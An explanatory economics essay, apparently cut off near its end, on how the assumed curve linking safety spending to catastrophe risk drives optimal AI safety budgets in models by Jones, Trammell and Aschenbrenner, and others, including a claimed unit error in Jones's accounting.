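# How the Assumed Link between Safety Spending and Catastrophe Risk Shapes Optimal Safety Budgets

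## Hazard, safety spending and the rule for an optimal budget

The economics of catastrophic risk treats protection against disaster as a good that a society pays for. Spending on safety research, monitoring or regulation lowers the chance of catastrophe but leaves less for consumption. Economists have long applied this reasoning to environmental damage and everyday mortality risks. In the past few years, several have extended it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the catastrophe they consider is human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control.

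Every model of this kind needs a hazard function, an assumed curve that gives the catastrophe risk for each level of safety spending. The optimal budget depends heavily on that curve, and for AI nobody has measured it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan calls a closely related quantity, the protection that a month of safety research provides, the central unknown. Modellers therefore pick a formula, often because it keeps the algebra short, and fit it to one or two expert guesses. Two formulas can fit the same guess and still imply very different budgets.

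### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate δ is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Added up over a period, it gives the cumulative hazard X, and the probability of surviving the period is e^(−X). This is because the probability of surviving a short interval dt is 1 − δdt, and the product of these probabilities across the period tends to e^(−X) as the intervals get shorter.

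In an example from Gan, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of survival is e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, so the risk over the year is about 11.3 percent. This is less than 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

When X is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe, and the two can be treated as equal with little error. At high risk, X is much larger than the probability. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe, for example, corresponds to an X of about 1.39. A safety programme that halved the hazard rate throughout would reduce X to about 0.69 and the chance of catastrophe to 50 percent, not to the 37.5 percent found by halving the probability directly.

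A "1 percent risk" can refer to a one-time risk or a yearly one. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models a one-time risk, in which a single catastrophe may happen at the end of a period of about ten years, after which the danger is over. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) models a hazard that recurs every year without end. A one-time risk of 1 percent leaves a 99 percent chance of surviving for good, while a hazard rate of 1 percent a year leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving one century and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five centuries.

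The two can be hard to tell apart over a short horizon. Jones's baseline of 1 percent over a decade is about 0.1 percent a year, roughly the present-day hazard rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, so the two models imply nearly the same risk for the next ten years. But if a hazard of 0.1 percent a year continued for a thousand years, the chance of survival would again be only 37 percent, and under any constant positive hazard it approaches zero over time. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate keeps falling fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

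A society facing a recurring hazard has to keep spending on safety, whereas spending on a one-time risk can end once the danger passes. Each year of safety bought against a recurring hazard is also worth somewhat less, because more danger lies ahead.

Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in dividing recurring hazards into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard accrues for every month that a dangerous system exists, while step hazard accrues with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term transition risk for danger that comes from developing technology. Jones's one-time risk resembles the step hazard of a single large advance. Slowing development adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

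### The choice between consumption and safety

Suppose that each person has income y, spends z on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − z. Let u(c) be the utility of consumption, δ(z) the risk of catastrophe at spending z, and V the value of surviving, measured in utility and discounted to the present. In Jones's model the person chooses z to make the following as large as possible:

u(y − z) + (1 − δ(z))V

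One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the utility that the dollar would have brought as consumption. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(z), the marginal return, and each unit of risk removed is worth V. At the best budget the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(z)V

Economists call this the first-order condition. It is hard to use directly, because utility has no natural unit and nobody has an intuition about the slope of δ. Jones rearranges it. Write η for the elasticity of risk to spending, the percentage fall in risk from a one percent rise in safety spending, so that η = −δ′(z)z/δ(z). Multiply both sides of the condition by z, and the right-hand side becomes ηδ(z)V. Then divide both sides by u′(c)c. With s for the share of income that goes to safety, z/c is the same thing as s/(1 − s), and the result is

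s/(1 − s) = η × δ(z) × V/(u′(c)c)

The ratio of the safety share to the consumption share equals the product of the elasticity, the remaining risk and the value of life. Dividing V by u′(c) converts the value of life from utility into dollars, and dividing the result by c converts it into years of consumption.

As a rough illustration, Jones assumes an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.018, so the optimal budget is a little under 1.8 percent of income. The assumed elasticity is modest, since raising the safety budget by one percent would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. With an elasticity of 0.1 and nothing else changed, the budget would be about 15 percent of income.

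This is a check on a budget more than a recipe for one, since the elasticity, the remaining risk and the marginal utility of consumption all depend on z themselves. There is also a small trap in the algebra. Multiplying by z introduces a false solution at z = 0: on any curve with a finite slope there, the elasticity at zero spending is zero, and the equation reduces to 0 = 0. To find out whether a budget of zero really is best, one has to go back to the first-order condition. On a curve with diminishing returns, zero is optimal when

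u′(y) > −δ′(0)V

that is, when even the first dollar buys less survival than it costs in consumption. This is a corner solution, an optimum at the edge of the possible range. On an S-shaped curve even this test can mislead, because a poor return on the first dollar says nothing about the thousandth.

With a recurring hazard, the same balance has to hold at every date. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once any safety spending is worthwhile, the planner sets consumption times its marginal utility equal to the product of an elasticity, the current hazard rate and the value of civilisation from that date on. That value falls as later catastrophes become more likely, so high expected hazards in the next century weaken the case for safety spending in this one.

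### What a life is worth, and to whom

The figure of 180 years comes from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to judge safety rules. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and the $10 million they would pay in total is the value of a statistical life. This value adds up many people's payments for small reductions in risk, and it does not measure what one person would pay to escape certain death.

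Jones divides a $10 million value of a statistical life by 2023 US consumption per person of $56,000, which gives about 180 years of consumption. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives higher values of $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. The 2023 value would raise Jones's result to about 236 years. This increase of about a third is small compared with the disagreement about the size of the risk or about how spending affects it.

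A more serious worry is that the value of a statistical life may not apply to a risk as large as extinction. According to EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2024), environmental rules only marginally reduce each person's chance of an early death, and the upper end of the usual range is 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1 percent risk of extinction is ten times that. Scaling up linearly gives Jones's headline figure of $100,000 per person to avoid it, which is more than a year's GDP per person. This objection has some force against the headline figure, but less against the first-order condition, which values only the last small reduction in risk, at the level of consumption people have left after paying.

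The statistical value also omits what people would pay for the survival of others or of generations not yet born. It is based on what they will pay for their own safety while everyone around them carries on living. Jones allows for future people by adding a separate term to V, but sets that term to zero in the baseline.

The curvature of utility, γ (Jones writes θ), determines how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Both models use a utility function whose marginal utility is c^(−γ). Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2, which Jones chooses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their simulation. When γ is above 1, this function needs an added constant. Without it, every level of consumption would have negative utility, and death, scored at zero, would seem preferable to living.

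Curvature has two opposing effects on the budget. As people grow richer, extra consumption loses value faster than survival does, so they give up a larger share of income for safety. If γ = 2 and V stays fixed, doubling consumption doubles the value of life measured in years of consumption. But curvature also limits large budgets. With γ = 2, giving up a fifth of consumption makes each remaining dollar worth 56 percent more, so the next dollar of safety spending must bring a larger benefit to be worthwhile.

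### Five curves

The remaining ingredient is δ(z), which can be a one-time probability or a hazard rate; the formulas are the same for both. Some models have no separate term for safety spending in this function, so they can't yield a safety budget. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates its numerical results with two such hazard rates, one that rises in step with the logarithm of consumption and another that rises toward an upper limit. When δ does depend on safety spending, five shapes cover most cases, and their formulas use δ₀ for the risk at zero spending.

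| Curve | Risk at spending z | Marginal return at zero spending | Elasticity of risk to spending | Risk at infinite spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ₀e^(−az) | aδ₀ | az | 0 |
| Exponential with floor | (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−az) | aφδ₀ | aφz / (φ + (1 − φ)e^(az)) | (1 − φ)δ₀ |
| Power law | δ₁z^(−k) | infinite | k | 0 |
| Logistic | δ₀(1 + e^(−bm)) / (1 + e^(b(z − m))) | bδ₀ / (1 + e^(bm)) | bz / (1 + e^(−b(z − m))) | 0 |
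| Zero risk at a finite cost | δ₀(1 − z/Z)^q up to z = Z, then 0 | qδ₀/Z | qz / (Z − z) below Z | 0, from z = Z on |

On the exponential curve, each extra unit of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and the parameter a sets that fraction. The version with a floor works the same way for a share φ of the risk, but spending cannot reduce the rest. On the power law, each doubling of spending multiplies the risk by 2^(−k), and δ₁ is the risk at one unit of spending. The logistic curve is steepest at z = m, so early spending does little if m is large. On the last curve, spending Z eliminates the risk, and returns diminish up to that point if q is above 1.

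A risk curve with constant elasticity k must be a power law, δ₁z^(−k). Constant elasticity means that the logarithm of risk falls by k for each unit rise in the logarithm of spending, so plotting one logarithm against the other gives a straight line with slope −k, and only a power law has such a graph. However, the power law is unrealistic near zero spending, where risk goes to infinity. A modeller can avoid this by starting the curve at some positive level of spending, or by shifting it to δ₀(1 + z/z₀)^(−k), which is finite at zero. The shifted curve has elasticity kz/(z₀ + z), which is not constant.

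So an elasticity of safety spending means little unless the spending level is also given, because the elasticity can change with the budget even when the technology of safety stays the same. For example, on an exponential curve where each additional one percent of income spent on safety removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the elasticity is 0.01 (Jones's rough figure) at a budget of 0.1 percent of income, 0.1 at 1 percent, and just above 1 at 10 percent.

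With a floor, the elasticity rises and then falls back toward zero as the removable risk runs out. If half the risk is removable, the elasticity cannot exceed 0.28, however effective the spending. Jones's results are consistent with this. At the optimal budgets, the elasticity ranges from 0.058 to 0.701 across the cases, compared with 0.01 in the rough calculation, and it exceeds 0.28 only in the case where 80 percent of the risk is removable. If someone concluded from these results that the elasticity for AI safety is typically around 0.2, that figure would mostly reflect the assumed floor.

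Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a constant elasticity, but with respect to the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. Their hazard rate is proportional to (1 − s)^β, where s is the share given up for safety. As a function of safety spending, this is the last curve in the table, with Z equal to all of income and q equal to β, so the hazard reaches zero only when nothing is left to consume.

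The elasticity of risk differs greatly depending on whether it is measured against consumption or safety spending. To calibrate β, the elasticity with respect to consumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would reduce that decade's risk of existential catastrophe, 1.85 percent, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Spending about 0.064 percent of the decade's consumption would therefore cut the risk by at least 5.4 percent or so, which requires a β above roughly 87. On the same curve, the elasticity of risk with respect to safety spending is only about 0.06 at $400 billion and near 0.9 at 1 percent of consumption. A single estimate can set β but can't determine the shape of the curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the exercise cannot show whether constant elasticity is a reasonable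 assumption in general.

Researchers in computer security have already debated how the shape of the curve linking spending to risk affects the optimal budget. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad classes of curves a firm should never spend more than 1/e, about 37 percent, of its expected loss from a breach. In the exponential case, a firm that stands to lose L, and faces a breach with probability δ₀e^(−az) after spending z, does best to spend ln(n)/n of its expected loss δ₀L, where n = aδ₀L is the expected loss that the first dollar averts. That fraction peaks at 1/e. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to many more curves, but papers by Willemson and Hausken show that it can fail where a curve violates Lelarge's assumptions. For example, it can fail if each dollar removes the same amount of risk until Z dollars have removed all of it.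 The firm should then spend Z whenever Z is less than the expected loss, so the optimal budget can be almost 100 percent of that loss.

Whether any safety spending is worthwhile depends on the curve's slope near zero spending, while long-run survival under a recurring hazard depends on its shape at high spending. On a power law the slope at zero is infinite, so some spending is always worthwhile however small the risk. On the other four curves, the best budget is zero if the risk is low enough or the technology weak enough. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main hazard function, the planner can spend nothing for decades. When they modify the function near zero spending so that the first dollar has an unlimited marginal return, the planner starts at once, but the hazard rate's eventual rate of decline does not change. Conversely, a floor on the hazard rate can change long-run survival without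 changing the decision to start. Compare a plain exponential curve with one on which only half the risk is removable but spending works twice as fast on that half. Their slopes at zero are identical, so the decision to start is the same on both. But if the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year, it never falls below 0.05 percent on the second curve, and over ten thousand years that alone brings the chance of survival below 1 percent, whatever the budget.

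## An exponential curve with a floor: Jones's 2025 estimate

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out an AI safety budget from an exponential curve with a floor and the value of a statistical life. If each of N people spends z (Jones writes x) on safety over a period of T years, the one-time risk at its end is

δ(z) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNz)

In the baseline, the risk without spending, δ₀, is 1 percent and the share of it that spending can remove, φ, is 0.5, so half a percentage point of risk remains however much people spend.

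The last parameter, α, sets how fast spending works, and few people have any intuition about its size. Jones gets at it through a more concrete question: if society devoted a full year of GDP to safety, what fraction of the removable risk would that eliminate? The answer, ξ, is 0.5 in the baseline. To get from ξ to α, choose units in which N is 1 and income over the whole period is also 1. A year of GDP is then 1/T, and α has to satisfy e^(−α/T) = 1 − ξ, so

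α = −T ln(1 − ξ)

which is close to ξT when ξ is small. With a period of ten years and ξ at 0.5, α is 6.93. Each year's worth of GDP halves whatever removable risk is left. The first takes the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, the next to 0.625 percent, and so on toward the floor.

Nobody has measured ξ, as Jones acknowledges. Jones ended a July 2025 talk by asking what evidence there is that mitigation spending is effective. The rough calculation in that talk used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent. In August, as in the March paper, Jones used 0.01 and 1 percent. The guesses about effectiveness differ by a factor of ten, but the guesses about risk differ by the same factor in the opposite direction, so both calculations give a budget of 1.8 percent.

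### The baseline budget

On this curve the marginal return −δ′(z) in the first-order condition, u′(c) = −δ′(z)V, is αφδ₀e^(−αz). Because income is 1, z is also s, the share of income that goes to safety. With the curvature of utility γ at 2, giving up a share s raises the marginal utility of consumption by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². Write W for φδ₀V/u′(y), which is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk. The condition becomes

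e^(αs) = αW(1 − s)²

To find W, Jones starts by valuing a life at $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years, so three-quarters of the value remains. Discounting at about 1 percent a year over those ten years reduces it to roughly 122 years of consumption. W is half a percent of that, or 0.61, which Jones rounds to 0.6.

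At s = 0.158, the left side is e^(1.095), about 3.0, and the right side is 6.93 × 0.61 × 0.709, also about 3.0. The best budget is therefore 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years. This spending totals 1.58 years of GDP, eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk, and leaves a total risk of 0.67 percent.

The condition depends on the removable risk, φδ₀, and not on the floor. For a one-time danger, a 1 percent risk that is half removable therefore has the same optimal budget as a 0.5 percent risk that is fully removable. The floor affects only how much risk remains after the money is spent.

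Jones then changes one parameter at a time. These are the cases that say most about the shape of the curve:

| Case | Best budget, percent of GDP a year | Risk left, percent | Share of removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.5) | 15.8 | 0.67 | 67% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93 | 33% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39 | 76% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93 | 15% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 87% |

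### Why a better technology can need less money

Raising φ always raises the budget, since there is more risk that spending can remove. Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the budget from 7.2 to 15.8 percent, but raising it further to 0.8 reduces the budget to 12.5 percent.

A higher ξ makes the first dollars of safety spending more productive, which favours a larger budget, but it also means that fewer dollars are needed to remove most of the removable risk. The first effect is stronger when ξ is low, but at high ξ people can buy most of the available safety cheaply and spend the rest of their money on consumption.

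Differentiating the condition with respect to α and setting the change in s to zero gives αs = 1, so the budget is largest when it eliminates 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the removable risk. With Jones's other parameters, this happens at a ξ of about 0.47, where the budget is 15.9 percent. The baseline ξ of 0.5 is almost exactly at this peak, so if the true value is much higher or lower, the baseline budget of 15.8 percent is too large. At a ξ of 0.99 the budget falls to 6.9 percent, slightly less than at 0.2.

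Jones also offers a shortcut formula, s ≈ W − 1/(ξT), which comes from replacing e^(αs) with 1 + αs and ignoring the rise in marginal utility. It works tolerably for small budgets. With the risk at 0.5 percent, it gives about 10 percent of GDP, against an exact answer of 8.3 percent. At the baseline it gives 40 percent, as Jones points out, which is far too high. It also misses the peak in optimal spending, because W − 1/(ξT) always rises with ξ, which implies that better safety technology always justifies more spending.

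### When the best budget is zero

At zero spending the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is αW. As s rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. If αW starts out below 1, the two never meet, and the best budget is zero. Since α is roughly ξT, Jones writes the test as

ξ × T × W < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, which is well above the level that justifies spending. A fivefold cut in either φ or ξ would reverse this conclusion, as would a baseline risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

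The test is needed because the first dollar's return is finite, at αφδ₀, and no later dollar on this curve returns more. In an article for Stanford's business school about Jones's results, Gilson (2026) interprets a budget of zero as a sign that the risk is negligible or that efforts to reduce it would be ineffective. That is right for this curve, but on a power law, a small risk and a weak technology would make the budget small, never zero.

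### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Jones's equations reproduce all these budgets, but the accounting behind them seems to contain a large mistake. Spending 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years costs each person about $88,000, at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The model uses inconsistent units. The formula for α defines 1 as ten years of GDP, so a single year counts as 1/T, while the value of life is measured in single years of consumption, so a life is worth 180. The model therefore counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one. Jones's opening estimate avoids this problem by spreading a willingness to pay of $100,000 over two decades, which gives 5 percent of GDP a year.

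To put both sides in the same units, divide the value of life by T. The T inside α then cancels, and zero is the best budget whenever

−ln(1 − ξ) × W < 1

At the baseline the product is 0.42, so the first dollar of safety spending buys 42 cents' worth of survival and the best budget is zero. Eleven of Jones's twelve parameter sets now give zero, although the one with ξ = 0.8 comes close to giving a positive budget. The exception also values a future population as large as the present one, and its best budget drops from 29.5 percent to about 5 percent. The rough figure of 1.8 percent comes from the same condition and is equivalent to 0.18 percent a year over a decade.

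The conclusions about shape hold up better than the amounts. Beyond a certain point, a better technology still needs less money, but that point moves to a ξ of about 0.99, where the budget is just over 2 percent of GDP a year. The test for a zero budget matters more than before because the baseline now fails it.

Safety spending is a bad buy if a whole year of GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk, but this doesn't show that AI safety is a bad buy in reality. A year of GDP is a strange point at which to calibrate the curve, because it is so far from current spending. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extends Jones's model, puts current US spending at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year. A year of US GDP is more than 15,000 times as much. On an exponential curve, a guess about the effect of spending that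 much also determines the effect of the first dollar.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that a much smaller sum, $400 billion over a decade, would cut the risk by at least a twentieth. That total is a little over 1 percent of one year's US GDP. If the first dollars work that well and, as in Jones's baseline, half the risk is removable, the best budget is about 2 percent of GDP a year, even after correcting the units. This is about twice the 1 percent minimum that Jones recommends, but it assumes that early spending is far more effective.

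### Ten million runs of one curve

Jones deals with uncertainty by drawing ten million random sets of parameters, each parameter uniformly from its own range. The ranges are 0 to 2 percent for the risk δ₀, 0 to 1 for φ, 0 to 0.99 for ξ, $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life, and 5 to 20 years for the period. In Jones's accounting, the best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent.

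The optimal budget is above zero but below 1 percent of GDP in fewer than two runs in a hundred, because it rises steeply once the first dollar pays for itself. With α at its baseline value, a first dollar that returns $1.09 is enough to justify spending 1 percent of GDP. The optimal budget is therefore usually either zero or large, and the 8.1 percent figure is an average over both cases.

The runs vary the parameters but all use the same exponential curve, so the spread of results doesn't reflect any doubt about whether returns to safety spending are exponential. If the curve were a power law, none of the ten million runs would end at zero spending, whatever the parameters. The share of runs that end at zero also depends heavily on the parameter ranges. When Jones lets the risk go up to 10 percent, that share falls to 12.8 percent, and the average budget rises to 20.7 percent of GDP. Correcting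 the units has the opposite effect, and more than four-fifths of the runs over the original ranges would then end at zero.

### Willingness to pay is not a budget

W measures the value of safety without accounting for its cost. Some studies estimate only this value. In the April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to turn a risky AI future into a safe one. They calculate this share for γ = 1 and describe the results as a lower bound, because with γ above 1 the planner would give up almost all consumption.

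For a chance p of immediate extinction, their calculation reduces to a short formula. With γ = 1, the welfare of a safe future is (ln C₀)/ρ + g/ρ², where g is the growth rate that AI brings, ρ is the discount rate and C₀ is initial consumption as a multiple of subsistence. The risk destroys a fraction p of this. Giving up a share w of consumption for ever costs −ln(1 − w)/ρ. The planner is indifferent when the two losses are equal, which gives

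w = 1 − e^(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

With a 10 percent risk, growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, w is 87.5 percent. Even with a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of delayed extinction, the planner would pay more than a tenth of consumption every year. The published figures correspond to a C₀ of about 47,000, which implies a very low subsistence level. If subsistence were a thousand times higher, w would fall to about 75 percent, so the result does not depend heavily on this choice.

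But the formula has no term for how much a dollar of safety spending reduces risk. It assumes the planner can pay to eliminate the risk entirely, and that option isn't available. In Jones's model, W is 0.61 whether ξ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, while the budget is 7.2, 15.8 and 12.5 percent, respectively. W is still 0.61 when ξ is low enough that the budget is zero.

Willingness to pay sets a ceiling on safety spending, and on an exponential curve that ceiling is below W. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's rule to the control of AI agents and concludes that an organisation should spend no more than about a third of the harm it expects to prevent. Applied to Jones's baseline, the rule caps total spending at 37 percent of 0.61, or about 0.22 years of consumption. Spread over a decade, that is 2.2 percent of consumption a year, however good the technology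 is.

Growiec and Prettner compare their figures with actual spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk, which they put at around $50 million in 2020, and call the underinvestment colossal. They may well be right, because the gap is so wide that spending many times more could be justified even if the money reduced risk only a little. But it has to reduce risk to some extent, since even a willingness to pay of 87.5 percent would not make the next billion dollars worth spending if it changed nothing.

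### Objections to the effectiveness term

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more but doubts that the benchmarks apply to AI. Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone but for which the protective technology is better and more clearly defined. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. AI safety has no equally clear method, which makes any value of ξ harder to defend.

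Chevalier also estimates the value of life implied by asteroid spending. On a rough guess, US programmes have halved the country's asteroid risk, from 2.4 in a million a year, at a total cost of about $3 billion. Over ten years and 340 million people, that comes to about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest.

Chevalier says that this calculation assumes constant returns and that worse returns would raise the implied value. The size of the increase depends on the curve, so past spending reveals how much a society values survival only if the curve is already known. If the $3 billion halved the risk along a plain exponential curve, the last dollar reduced risk 69 percent as much as the average dollar, and the implied value rises only to about $1.1 million. If instead half the asteroid risk is a floor that spending cannot lower, the money has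 already removed nearly all the risk it could, the last dollar achieved almost nothing, and the implied value could be arbitrarily high.

Free-riding also affects how effective safety spending is. The formula depends on Nz, everyone's combined spending, which Jones treats as a single person's choice. Chevalier expects other countries to free-ride on American research, and some to take more risks if the United States holds back its own AI development. Either response would mean that each American dollar reduces risk, on net, by less than α implies.

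Much of the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum has been about prices. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a post about Jones's paper, pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for around $5,000, about 1/2,000 of the $10 million in the model. The later post that extends the model replies that the two numbers measure different things, since $10 million is what people would pay to save a life and $5,000 is what it costs to save one. The comparable cost for AI safety has to be calculated from the risk curve, and at Jones's baseline the first dollars save lives at about $16 million each.

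The extension adds foreign aid to the choice between consumption and safety, and uses aid budgets to infer how much people care about strangers. This raises the rough budget from 1.8 to 4 percent of GDP by making survival worth more, but adds no evidence on what spending achieves. The post also misstates Jones's effectiveness assumption as a 1 percent reduction in the risk if the entire economy went to safety. An elasticity of 0.01 means that a 1 percent larger safety budget reduces the risk by 0.01 percent. If a full year of GDP lowered the risk only from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, each person would give up $56,000 of consumption for a survival gain worth about $1,000.

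## Power laws in long-run growth models: Aschenbrenner and Trammell

Jones's exponential curve covers a one-time risk, whereas a recurring hazard changes as the economy grows. Richer societies have more dangerous technology, but they are also willing to give up more for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner put both effects into one model in the original version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), which the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published as a working paper in 2020. The economist Philip Trammell co-wrote the 2024 version, which has a different hazard function. Both functions have constant elasticities, but at today's small safety budgets the original function is a power law and the 2024 function is practically an exponential curve.

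### Consumption and safety as separate outputs

Aschenbrenner divides the economy into two sectors. One produces consumption goods, C in total, and the other produces safety goods, H in total, which range from pollution control to laboratory equipment that stops engineered pathogens from escaping. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄C^ε H^(−k)

where δ̄ sets the overall level. (Aschenbrenner writes β for k, but β means something else in the 2024 version.) A one percent rise in consumption output raises the hazard by ε percent, and a one percent rise in safety output lowers it by k percent. If k is 0.3, doubling safety output cuts the hazard by 19 percent, whether the doubling is from one million dollars to two million or from one trillion to two trillion.

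C and H are totals for the whole economy, because the climate responds to total emissions and the chance of a pathogen escaping depends on the total amount of hazardous research. The size of the economy therefore affects the hazard, which changes by a factor of 2^(ε − k) when both outputs double. Aschenbrenner calls ε − k the scale effect and treats it as a measure of how fragile the world is.

Suppose first that safety always gets the same share of workers and scientists. Both sectors then grow at the same rate, and the hazard grows at ε − k times that rate. Take output growth of 3 percent a year and a hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year. If k exceeds ε by 0.1, the hazard halves about every 230 years, and the cumulative hazard over all future time is one-third, which gives a 72 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If ε exceeds k by 0.1, the hazard doubles about every 230 years,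 and catastrophe is eventually certain.

A planner who chooses the shares would follow a version of Jones's budget rule. With ℓ for the consumption sector's share of workers and ṽ for the value of life in years of consumption, the best split satisfies

(1 − ℓ)/ℓ = kδṽ / (1 − εδṽ)

The numerator is still the product of elasticity, risk and the value of life. The denominator is new because consumption now adds to the hazard, so consuming less lowers the hazard directly as well as freeing resources for safety. The new denominator makes little difference when risk is low. With k at 0.1, ε at 0.5, a life worth 180 years of consumption and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it raises the safety share from 1.8 to 1.9 percent. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, it raises the share from 15 to 64 percent.

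### When catastrophe becomes unavoidable

If k is larger than ε, growth alone makes the world safer. As people grow richer, they shift almost all workers and scientists into safety if γ, the curvature of utility, is high enough. Otherwise, the safety sector's share shrinks toward zero.

If ε is larger than k, survival requires a rising share for safety, and even that may not be enough. Suppose that people stop raising their own consumption and put all further growth into safety. With population growing at rate n, total consumption still grows at n. Safety output grows at n + g, where g is the growth in output per person that research makes possible. The hazard therefore grows at

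εn − k(n + g)

which is negative only if ε is less than k(1 + g/n). In Aschenbrenner's model g is proportional to n, because a larger population has more scientists, and the ratio g/n is low when returns to research diminish quickly. If g equals n, catastrophe is unavoidable once ε reaches twice k, unless living standards fall without end.

This result depends on a population that grows forever. If the population is constant and productivity grows for other reasons, the first term disappears. A society can then reduce the hazard, however large ε is, by holding consumption steady while safety output grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this setup in their later model.

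### A share of consumption in place of safety output

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the economy could produce consumption of A, which grows at a constant rate g. People consume a share x of it and give up the rest, s = 1 − x, by paying for safety services or by banning dangerous kinds of production. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

a form close to one that the economist Nancy Stokey used for pollution in 1998. (This α is unrelated to the α in Jones's model.)

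The exponent α is positive, so the hazard rises with technology as long as the share consumed stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner want to grant that technology has made the world more dangerous and would go on doing so if policy never changed. They also require β to be greater than α. Replacing x with C/A shows why:

δ = δ̄A^(α − β) C^β

With consumption held fixed, the hazard falls as A grows only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, only a fall in consumption to zero could prevent catastrophe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard such a fall as another way of destroying civilisation. β must also be greater than 1 for safety spending to have diminishing returns.

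The older function can be written in the same terms. If the two sectors have the same productivity and the population is constant, then C = Ax and H = As, and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄A^(ε − k) x^ε s^(−k)

The scale effect, ε − k, replaces α, so assuming that α is positive limits the later model to worlds that growth makes more dangerous. The requirement that β exceed α becomes ε > ε − k, which always holds.

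The two functions differ in how policy enters, but when nearly everything goes to safety, s is close to 1 and both reduce to a power of x. At today's budgets, x is close to 1 and s is tiny, so the older function varies as s^(−k), a power law, while the newer one varies as (1 − s)^β, which is close to e^(−βs). With β at 87, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calibrated value, doubling the safety share from 0.1 to 0.2 percent removes 8 percent of the remaining hazard, doubling it from 1 to 2 percent removes 59 percent, and doubling it from 5 to 10 percent removes 99 percent. Under the power law with k at 0.1, each of those doublings removes 7 percent.

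Because both papers use the term "constant elasticity", a reader could easily make the serious mistake of using one paper's value of β in the other. In the older function, an exponent of 87 on safety output would mean that a one percent larger safety budget cuts the hazard by more than half.

### Why the hazard rises and then falls

Once any safety spending is worthwhile, the planner keeps the following two sides equal, where v is the value of civilisation from that date on:

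C × u′(C) = βδv

While the planner spends nothing on safety, C equals A. With γ above 1, the left side falls as people grow richer, because extra consumption quickly loses value. The right side rises, because the hazard grows at α times the growth rate and the future becomes more valuable. In a poor society the left side is larger, so the first dollar does more good as consumption than as safety spending, and the best budget is zero. The two sides become equal at a single date, and from then on the planner gives up a growing share of consumption.

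Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. They simulate it with growth and discounting both at 2 percent a year, γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. Year 0 is 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and they set the hazard in year 75, the present, at about 0.1 percent a year.

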